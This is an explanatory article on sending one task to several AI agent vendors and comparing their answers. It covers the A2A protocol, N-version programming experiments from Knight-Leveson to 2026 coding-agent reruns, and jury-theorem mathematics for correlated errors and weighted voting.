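# Sending one task to several AI vendors and comparing the answers

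## What does it mean to send one task to several vendors?

Redundant delegation means giving the same task to several AI vendors who work separately and comparing their results. A vendor is a company that sells the work of an AI agent. An agent is a program that runs on a trained AI model, called its base model, and carries out a job in several steps, often with tools such as web search or a code editor. The client is the person, company or program that assigns the task and receives the result. Patients do something similar when they ask a second doctor about a diagnosis. The client often cannot judge the work directly and usually cannot watch it in progress, so it uses other vendors' answers as evidence of whether the work is good.

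### What the client can see

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives these roles fixed names. It is an open standard that lets one company's software hand work to another company's agent over the internet. Google announced it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the first stable version to 12 March 2026, and *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations now back the standard. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

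An exchange begins with an Agent Card, a machine-readable file in which a vendor lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The client's software reads the card and sends a message. The agent may reply directly to a small request. For anything longer, it opens a task, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "the fundamental unit of work". Each task has its own identifier and a status that changes as the work goes on. The agent returns the result of a task as an artifact, which the specification describes as "an output (e.g., a document, image, structured data)". The term is useful for anything an agent returns, from a single word to a working program.

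One of the standard's guiding principles is "Opaque Execution", which means that agents cooperate based on what they advertise and what they send each other, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". According to Ghumare, the client does not get access to the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Such an agent is called opaque. It may also pass part of the job to a subcontractor, and the exchange does not require the vendor to disclose this.

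The client can't tell from a task's status whether the answer is right. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, describes the status COMPLETED as meaning that a task finished successfully, but the vendor's own server sets that status, so a wrong answer can be marked COMPLETED too. The reference also lists every standard field of the Agent Card, including the vendor's name, the agent's version and an icon, but there is no field for the base model. Two vendors with different names and prices may run the same model, and the client would learn this only if a vendor disclosed it.

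A2A also has no operation for comparing artifacts. A client that wants three opinions opens three tasks, each with its own identifier, and compares the results itself. It also has to keep the tasks the same. An agent can pause a task with the status INPUT_REQUIRED to ask for more information. If the client answers only the vendor that asked, the others continue with a vaguer version of the task.

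### Four jobs

Four invented jobs will serve as examples. The client in each is a company that buys cardboard packaging from outside suppliers.

A company wants to know whether clause 14 of its contract with a supplier lets it leave early without paying a fee. Each vendor returns one word, yes or no, so comparing two answers takes no effort.

The company also needs a function, a small piece of program code, that computes the interest on late payments. The function takes an amount, a yearly rate, a due date and a payment date, and returns the interest owed. Two correct functions can be written very differently, so comparing them means running both. They can also return different but defensible answers if the company did not specify how many days to count in a year. On an invoice of €10,000 that is 30 days late, at 8% a year, the interest is €65.75 with a 365-day year and €66.67 with the 360-day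 year common in banking.

The company is considering a new supplier and wants a report on the supplier's owners, finances and any lawsuits. No two vendors will return the same text, and each report may mix true statements with false ones and leave out something important.

The last job is to buy 5,000 boxes from whichever approved seller is cheapest this week. The artifact is a confirmation, but the purchase is what matters. The purchase is a side effect, which is a change in the world outside the artifact. If a company gives this job to three vendors, each may place the order, and the company may end up with 15,000 boxes.

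### From triple hardware to AI agents

Engineers used redundancy long before there were AI vendors. Where a computer failure would be dangerous, they ran three identical machines on the same inputs and connected them to a voter, a simple device that passed on whatever value at least two of the machines produced. If one machine broke, the output would still be correct. This protects against physical faults, which affect one machine at a time, but not against a mistake in the program, because all three machines run the same program.

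In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a method for software called N-version programming. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, several independent teams write a program from the same requirements document, a computer runs every version on each input, and a majority vote or a similar rule determines the output. Avizienis later expressed the hoped-for gain as a formula, in which the chance that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as the number of versions grows, provided that each version fails rarely and independently of the others. But in the Knight-Leveson experiment of 1986, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

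Machine learning researchers use a related idea, the ensemble. They train several models on the same problem, with different samples of the data or different starting points, and then average the predictions or take a vote. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees. Unlike a client of outside vendors, the builder of an ensemble owns the models and usually has cases with known answers, and so can measure how often each model errs and which models err together.

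Redundant delegation borrows from all of these, but its economics differ from those of N-version programming. Recruiting several teams of programmers was expensive, whereas Ron and colleagues call it straightforward to generate many versions of a program with AI coding agents. The client may also duplicate something other than a program. For the interest function, the company can keep three programs running side by side for years, as Chen and Avizienis had in mind. For the contract clause, the vendors' agents themselves serve as the versions, and the clause is the input.

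### Masking, detecting and selecting

An aggregator turns the artifacts into one result. It can be a voting rule, a program or another AI model. The client may want the extra answers for three quite different purposes, and what the aggregator should do depends on the purpose.

Masking an error means outvoting it. Three vendors answer the question about clause 14, two return yes and one returns no, and the company acts on the yes. If the no was the error, it disappears without anyone investigating, which appeals to a client with thousands of clauses and few lawyers. If the two yes answers were wrong, the vote discards the only correct answer. The jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Masking also needs a majority, meaning more than half the votes. If three interest functions return three different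 amounts, there is no majority, and with five vendors the largest group may have only two votes, which is a plurality.

Two vendors are enough to detect an error, because the client only has to notice that their answers differ. It then escalates the question, passing it to a person or to a more expensive check. The comparison does not show which vendor is wrong, and it misses any error that both vendors share. Suppose that two vendors each misread 10 clauses out of 100. If they misread different clauses, they disagree on 20, the client's lawyer reads those 20, and no mistake gets through. If they misread the same 10 in the same way, they never disagree, and the client accepts 10 wrong answers. Engineers call it a coincident failure when two versions fail on the same input, and an undetected error when the comparison accepts a wrong answer. Both vendors are 90% accurate in either case, so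 the client cannot judge from accuracy figures alone how much protection it is buying.

With three vendors, a client can choose between masking errors and detecting them by changing the voting rule. Accepting any majority keeps work moving, while requiring all three to agree sends more cases to a person and lets fewer errors through. Engelland reports in *Why consensus is not verification* that some code review tools already use both rules, with a majority vote for routine decisions and unanimous consent for irreversible ones.

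The company could select the best of three supplier reports or merge all three into one. Voting can do harm here. If only one vendor mentions a pending lawsuit against the supplier, a majority vote would drop it, although finding something that others missed is a good reason to hire a second researcher. A client who merges the reports would keep the lawsuit and check it. But merging also lets in claims that a vendor made up unless somebody checks them, so it requires a judge of quality, while counting votes does not.

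### Repeated sampling, debate and review

Three other arrangements also produce several opinions from AI systems, and advertising tends to run them together with redundant delegation.

The simplest arrangement is to put the same question to one model several times. Language models generally pick their words with an element of chance, so the answers can differ, and taking a vote among them removes some chance errors. The vote doesn't correct what the model learned wrongly, much as running a program on three identical computers doesn't correct a mistake in the program. Giving each copy a different role helps somewhat. Engelland describes two AI advisors, Adrian and Elara, that Zafar Khan, an architect at Thomson Reuters, built on a single model. He gave them different analytical priorities, and they reached different conclusions about the same corporate deal. Engelland still expects such designs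 to help only up to a point, because both advisors share the same training and blind spots. Two vendors that rent the same base model fall somewhere between this case and using fully separate models, since they share a model but may use different instructions, tools and sources.

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. According to Engelland's survey of the research, debate produces better reasoning than a single model does alone. But once agents have read each other's answers, they no longer provide independent evidence, and a unanimous last round may mean only that one agent persuaded the others. A client that wants both independent answers and a debate can record each agent's answer before the debate starts.

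In a review, one agent produces the work and another evaluates it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Critique, a feature of Microsoft's research agent Researcher that works this way with models from different companies. Review can involve voting without being redundant delegation. Quarkus' *Parallel voting and adaptive model selection* sends one short story to three AI critics, who score its style, its originality and its power to engage. The program averages the scores, and an editor agent rewrites the story until the average reaches 8.5 or five rounds have passed. All three critics vote on the same story, and in the basic version all the agents run on the same model. In the case of the interest function, a reviewer who reads the code may follow the programmer's reasoning into the same mistake, while a second vendor who has never seen the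 code returns another function, and the client can run both on the same invoices.

### What companies sell in 2026

Several products now offer part of this. Microsoft has a Model Council in Researcher, which can generate multiple reports for the same query using OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. A company's administrator must first allow access to Anthropic's models. The search company Perplexity launched its own Model Council in February 2026. It sends a question to three models at once, and a fourth, the "chair", writes a single answer. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that the answer also shows where the models agree and disagree, so a user can treat disagreement as a warning to slow down.

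Both products compare base models, but the client still deals with one vendor, Microsoft or Perplexity, which chooses the models, writes the instructions and runs the aggregator. If the models all use the same search tool, one bad source can affect every answer.

A client that wants separate vendors has to combine them itself, and developers' tools have made this easier. Microsoft (2026) describes workflows in which outside agents reached through A2A work alongside agents from any other provider, in sequence, concurrently, by handoff or in a group chat. The concurrent arrangement is the one that suits redundant delegation, because in a sequence or a group chat later agents can build on earlier answers. Version 1.15.0 of LangChain4j, a Java toolkit for building AI agents, added a voting pattern that sends one input to several agents in parallel and combines their answers using a rule the developer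 supplies.

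## Do separately written programs fail on different inputs?

A second vendor is worth paying for only if it correctly handles some inputs that the first gets wrong. The simplest calculation of the benefit assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one program's failure on an input does not change the odds that another will fail on it. Suppose two vendors each supply an interest function that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong. If the failures are independent, both functions will get the same invoice wrong only once in a million invoices. Engineers have been testing this assumption since the 1980s, first with student programmers and lately with AI coding agents, and it has held up poorly with both.

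### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs from a single specification. It described a simplified anti-missile system that reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson drew a fresh set of 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program and hidden the overlap they were looking for.

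In 1984 they ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Even by that strict standard, six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

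The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and predicted counts, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

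One of the California programs failed on 97 inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of those, so a shared classroom does not explain the overlap. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed on any of the same inputs.

About half of the faults in the collection involved two or more programs. In one case, the specification required programs to compare angles, and four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the results differed in borderline cases. In another case, programmers had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on a weak grasp of numerical analysis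 and geometry, not on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Avizienis, one of the two inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that undergraduates and graduates working without a prescribed method had not done N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics. That group developed 20 programs by a method close to the critics' own and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson about independence.

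One of the objections does matter to a client who compares answers. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote goes wrong only if most of the programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, whether or not the wrong answers matched, because a system that cannot deliver an answer has failed too. That is the right standard for an aircraft, but the company with the interest function can tolerate two different wrong amounts, since a person then checks the invoice. Only identical wrong amounts do damage. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where a comparison could have missed an error.

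Voting did help the student programs. On average, a single version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 0.00004. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the triples were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why hard inputs break independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written by people who never meet should tend to fail on the same inputs. Their model starts from all the programs that somebody could write from a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

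Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Because nobody coordinated the two, both fail with probability θ(x)². The client does not know which input will come next, so the chance that both programs fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that gives the result:

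P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E stands for the average over inputs. The first term on the right is the square of the mean failure rate, which is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

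Suppose that half of all the interest functions a vendor might write mishandle invoices that run across 29 February, that these invoices make up 1% of the total, and that no function fails on anything else. The mean failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two functions would both fail with probability 0.005², or 0.000025, which is one invoice in 40,000. But two functions chosen at random both have the flaw a quarter of the time, so both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. That is one invoice in 400, 100 times as often as independence predicts. Once the first function has failed, the invoice must run across 29 February, so the chance that the second also fails is 50% rather than 0.5%.

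Voting does even worse in this example. At least two of the three functions fail on exactly half of the leap-day invoices, so if the failing functions return the same wrong amount, the majority is wrong on 0.5% of all invoices. A single function has the same failure rate at a third of the price. Requiring all three to agree works better, because they all fail together on only one leap-day invoice in eight, and the company can send any invoice they disagree on to a person.

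If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, adding programs to a majority vote makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input. Eckhardt and Lee consider a case where 60% of programs fail on one set of inputs. A majority of three is then wrong on about 65% of that set, and a majority of five on about 68%. They thought such cases unlikely in practice. They also modelled a more ordinary population of programs, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no input on which more than a tenth of the programs fail. If those programs failed independently, five versions would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but it takes seventeen when the model accounts for some inputs being harder than others.

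The formula explains the overlap but does not predict its size for a new task, because nobody knows θ in advance. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating θ would require many programs for the same job. That was not feasible for a company paying human teams, but it can now be done by running coding agents repeatedly.

### Can different methods do better than independence?

Eckhardt and Lee treat both programs as draws from the same population. A client can instead try to make the populations different, by choosing vendors with different models, tools or programming languages. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that a program made by method A and one made by method B both fail becomes:

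P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. Suppose that half of the functions made by method A fail on leap-day invoices, and half of those made by method B fail on a different 1% of invoices, say those with a partial payment. No invoice makes functions from both methods fail. The covariance is −0.000025, which exactly cancels the product of the two failure rates, so the two functions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

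*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports a case from tests of nuclear reactor protection software in which two programs had faults in similar functions that produced a yes-or-no value. One function always gave 1 when it failed and the other always gave 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming, in a real application, that inputs that are hard for programs written with one method will tend to be easy for programs written with another (negative covariance). They do think it reasonable to expect some benefit from variety, since two equally reliable methods are unlikely to be error-prone on exactly the same inputs. But if one method is much less reliable, a pair of programs written with different methods can be worse than a pair written with the better method. With a majority vote among three programs, even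 the general preference for variety no longer holds, because one can construct cases in which three different methods do worse than one method used three times.

### Ambiguous specifications and masked errors

Separately written programs sometimes share faults because the client's instructions were unclear. Bishop, reviewing the experiments of the 1970s and 1980s, identifies ambiguous and incomplete specifications as the major cause of the faults that versions shared. These faults also tended to survive testing. In a German experiment on reactor software, the specification caused 12 of the original 104 faults and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testers catch slips in the code, but a test written from the same unclear specification is likely to contain the same misreading.

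The company's interest function could go wrong in this way. If the contract uses a 360-day year but the request doesn't mention it and every vendor assumes 365 days, all the functions will agree and be wrong, and adding vendors won't help. But unclear instructions don't always produce matching errors. In a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, seven faults remained when Bishop and his colleagues compared the finished programs, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one program, because the teams had read the text differently. In such cases, comparing the programs exposes the ambiguity, and the client can correct the request.

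Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. For example, an alarm might be designed to sound if any one of several conditions is true. A program that calculates one condition wrongly still sounds the alarm correctly whenever another condition is true, which Bishop calls error masking. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. If the correct output is "no alarm" on 5% of inputs, two programs with unrelated internal errors will fail together about 20 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

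The launch interceptor specification contains many such either-or steps, and Bishop suspected that it might be close to a worst case for this effect. That is a reason not to assume that other tasks would show a result as large as Knight and Leveson's, although the students did make some of the same specific mistakes.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues published a repetition of the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They kept the original specification word for word, along with the 15 worked examples, the 200-case entry test and the million random inputs. They tested 69 configurations, drawn from five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Of the other 21, twelve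 never delivered the required program, five produced programs that crashed at once, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the test.

If the 48 programs had failed independently, at least two of them would have been expected to fail together on 115 inputs. They did so on 429, or 3.7 times as many. That ratio is smaller than the students' ratio of nearly ten, but it understates the agents' tendency to fail on the same inputs, because one very poor program raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, about three joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

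The table compares the two experiments. The Knight-Leveson mean for triples is a rounded figure.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the entry test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures per million inputs, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
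| Joint failures expected under independence | about 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible triples of the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they present as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. But voting cut the students' failures by a factor of more than fifteen and the agents' by a factor of three, so the students' triples did better than the agents' even though the students' single programs were worse.

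One program produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, which raised the average to 387 per program. The other 47 average about 173, and a drop from there to roughly 131 is much less impressive. The median is zero for both single programs and triples because 27 of the programs never failed. Among the five coding tools, only Codex had no failures in its admitted programs, so a client who happened to choose it would have gained nothing from a vote.

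Voting did protect against the one terrible program, since no triple failed more than 419 times. About 68% of the triples never failed, and the remaining 32% averaged about 416 failures each, almost exactly the maximum. A shared mistake could explain this split. Eighteen programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures, largely on the same inputs. If all eighteen shared one mistake, 31% of the possible triples would contain at least two of them, and in those triples the mistake would win the vote. This is the Eckhardt-Lee model with one small group of hard inputs, on which somewhat more than a third of the programs fail.

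The failures were concentrated in two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but very different if the triangle is flat. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

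The entry test had little chance of catching it, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake does not look like one of these, because the wording is clear enough and the programs got the geometry wrong. A pair of conditions about angles is a better example of ambiguity. The text does not specify whether a program should measure the inside of an angle or go round the outside, and under the specification's rounding rule the two approaches give different answers in very close cases. Programs by one Gemini model used a different approach from the reference program, so they were counted as wrong. Four decades earlier, the same rounding rule had caused errors in the programs of the students who compared cosines.

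Programs from different vendors or in different languages still failed on some of the same inputs. Ron and colleagues calculated the error correlation for pairs of programs, which equals 1 if the two fail on exactly the same inputs and is defined only if both have failed at least once. Of the 158 such pairs from different coding tools, 87 had a correlation of exactly 1. Rival companies' models may share errors because the companies train on much of the same public text and code, and because some models are built from others or trained on their outputs.

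The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for forty years, so the models' training data may have included it. Each configuration produced just one program, so a second run would give somewhat different counts. The lower failure rate doesn't reliably show that agents now program better than people. According to The Shape of Code, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, which probably suffered from its reliance on students.

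### Twelve models on 224 problems

In a larger study that followed in July, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 problems from programming contests. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in all. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests. They then ran the rest on a fuller set of about thirty tests per problem, including awkward cases such as the largest permitted input.

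The study measured reliability as the chance that a program, or a majority vote of several programs, passes every test for a problem. Reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five, so using five programs instead of one reduced failures from 12 problems in 100 to 9.

To see how much of this shortfall came from shared errors, they compared the gain with what the same programs would have achieved if they had failed independently. Three programs achieved 0.43 of that independent gain and five achieved 0.44. With the reliability figures above, this implies that three independent programs would have reached roughly 0.93 and five roughly 0.95. Extra votes that repeat earlier errors add little information, which statisticians describe by giving an effective number of votes smaller than the number cast.

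The choice of model made the most difference. When a single model wrote every version, the share of the possible gain fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Using one language throughout lowered it only to 0.37, and using one style of prompt hardly changed it. A client who wants variety should therefore first compare the vendors' base models, because sending different instructions to the same model adds less variety than using different models, at least for this kind of task.

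Some pairs of models complemented each other better than others. Groups of three programs drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 69%. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which had a reliability of 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

The programs failed together most on boundary cases. There, 72% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, compared with about 66% on ordinary tests, and the average overlap was also much stronger. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this, since many programmers, human or AI, forget to consider such inputs.

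Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand to find the causes. In one problem, which involved deciding how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. In other problems, the programs used a slow method where a direct formula existed and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models produced none.

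None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier systems, and stronger models made fewer of the simple errors that the weaker ones shared, so failures may overlap less among the best current vendors. Nogueira and colleagues argue that their setting otherwise favoured independent failures, because contest problems are short and precise while real jobs are full of ambiguity. This is only partly convincing, since the reactor teams in England, Norway and Finland mostly interpreted their unclear requirements differently, and comparing the programs can catch such differences.

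## When does a majority beat the best single vendor?

In the July study of twelve coding models, no combination of models was more reliable than the strongest model alone. A client who pays three vendors and follows the majority might have done as well by hiring only the best of the three, and saved two thirds of the money. Whether the majority beats the best vendor depends on how close the vendors are in accuracy, how much their errors overlap, how many answers are possible, and what a vendor does when it doesn't know the answer. A theorem from 1785 covers the simplest case, and later writers have dropped its assumptions one by one.

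### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that chooses between two possible answers by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two premises for his result: every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

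Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, write the probability that a majority of N voters is right as:

P_N = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), for h from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N.

Suppose each of three vendors answers 80% of the company's yes-or-no contract questions correctly. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 94.2% with five such vendors and 98.0% with nine. By the same theorem, if each vendor is right less than half the time, adding vendors makes the majority worse, as Eckhardt and Lee found for inputs on which most programs fail.

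### Unequal vendors

Now suppose that one vendor is right 90% of the time and the other two 70% of the time, still independently. The majority is right if all three vendors are right (0.441), if the best vendor and exactly one other are right (0.378), or if the two weaker vendors are right and the best is wrong (0.049). That adds up to 86.8%, so the company would do better with the best vendor alone.

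Giving the better vendor more say is the obvious remedy. Nitzan and Paroush published the best possible weights in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman give the same rule. Each voter's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The group picks the answer with the greater total weight, and no other way of combining independent votes is right more often. The weights use logarithms because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and multiplying numbers adds their logarithms.

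A vendor that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. Two vendors that are each right 70% of the time have weights of 0.85, or 1.69 together, so the optimal vote always follows the best vendor. For three voters, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan explain in *Are Two Better than One?* that a simple majority beats the best voter if any two of the weights add up to more than the third. Two equally accurate weaker vendors would each have to be right more than 75% of the time, because two vendors with odds of 3 to 1 exactly match one with odds of 9 to 1.

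Weaker voters can still help as tie-breakers. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best members alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two best members when they agree and lets the other three decide when they don't.

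To use the rule, the client has to know how accurate each vendor is. The rule also assumes that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. If nearly all of the company's contracts allow an early exit, Shapley and Grofman would require a larger weighted majority before accepting a no.

### Vendors that share errors

Vendors that never communicate can still err together, as the separate programmers and coding agents did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such errors to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods.

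In a simple model of correlated errors, all the vendors share a single draw with probability c, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they answer independently. Each vendor is right with probability p, and the error correlation between any two vendors is c. A majority of N vendors is then right with probability c × p + (1 − c) × P_N, where P_N is the accuracy of a majority of N independent vendors. If p > 1/2, P_N approaches 1 as N grows, but the majority's accuracy approaches only 1 − c × (1 − p), because adding vendors doesn't correct shared errors.

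The table gives the accuracy of a majority when each vendor is right 80% of the time.

| Number of vendors | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 94.0% | 88.0% |

At c = 0.6, one vendor that is right 90% of the time beats a majority vote of any number of vendors that are each right 80% of the time.

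This model is kind to voters, because the vendors are fully independent whenever they don't share a draw. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a less forgiving one, in which every question has a difficulty that affects all the vendors. A vendor's score on a question combines this shared difficulty with some random variation of its own, both following a bell curve, and the vendor errs when its score falls below a threshold. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two vendors' scores. Turkmen and colleagues prove that with an unlimited number of equally accurate vendors, the error rate still does not fall below

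Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This floor is the chance that a question is so hard that most vendors get it wrong.

Turkmen and colleagues measured an average latent correlation of 0.55 among twelve models on medical exam questions. At that correlation, vendors that are each right 80% of the time can't exceed 87.2% accuracy together, however many are used. This limit applies to the best possible way of combining the answers as well as to majority voting. The proof assumes that all vendors are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated.

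Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion without a model of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes are independent only if all their common causes are held fixed, including any misleading evidence. But voters who see misleading evidence are more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other premise. The entry therefore rejects the idea that a huge group is infallible. It presents instead a version of the theorem in which voters are competent on most questions but not all, and larger groups are more reliable but never certain to be right.

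### The effective number of votes

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish turns the average error correlation ρ among k vendors into an effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The formula for the equivalent number of independent votes comes from the variance of an average. If k measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k. The average of n independent measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ), which *Why Are Experts Correlated?* also uses for the equivalent number of independent experts. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so vendors with an average correlation of 0.4 are never equivalent to more than 2.5 independent votes.

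The effective number of votes is useful as a warning about overlap, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because the formula measures the variance of an average. Suppose that three vendors are each right 80% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.3. The formula gives 1.9 effective votes, and each pair fails together on 8.8% of questions. If all three vendors always fail together on those questions, the majority is wrong on 8.8% of questions and right on 91.2%. If exactly two vendors fail each time, the three pairs fail on different questions, so the majority is wrong on 26.4% and right on 73.6%, which is worse than a single vendor.

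Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in the 1990s. He showed that a majority can still beat a typical voter if the average correlation stays below a limit. If three vendors are each right 80% of the time and the correlation between any two is ρ, each pair fails together with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The majority fails only if at least one of the three pairs fails together, so its error rate is at most 0.12 + 0.48ρ. This is below a single vendor's error rate of 0.2 when ρ is less than one sixth. At higher correlations, the outcome also depends on how often all three vendors fail together.

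### More than two answers

If the company asks which of four notice periods applies to a contract, three vendors can give three different answers, and the company may have to accept a plurality. According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), List and Goodin extended the jury theorem to plurality voting in 2001. In their version, voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. If each vendor picks the right notice period 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time, a vote among three independent vendors, with ties broken at random, is right 44.8% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a vote among vendors with 40% accuracy would be less accurate than a single vendor.

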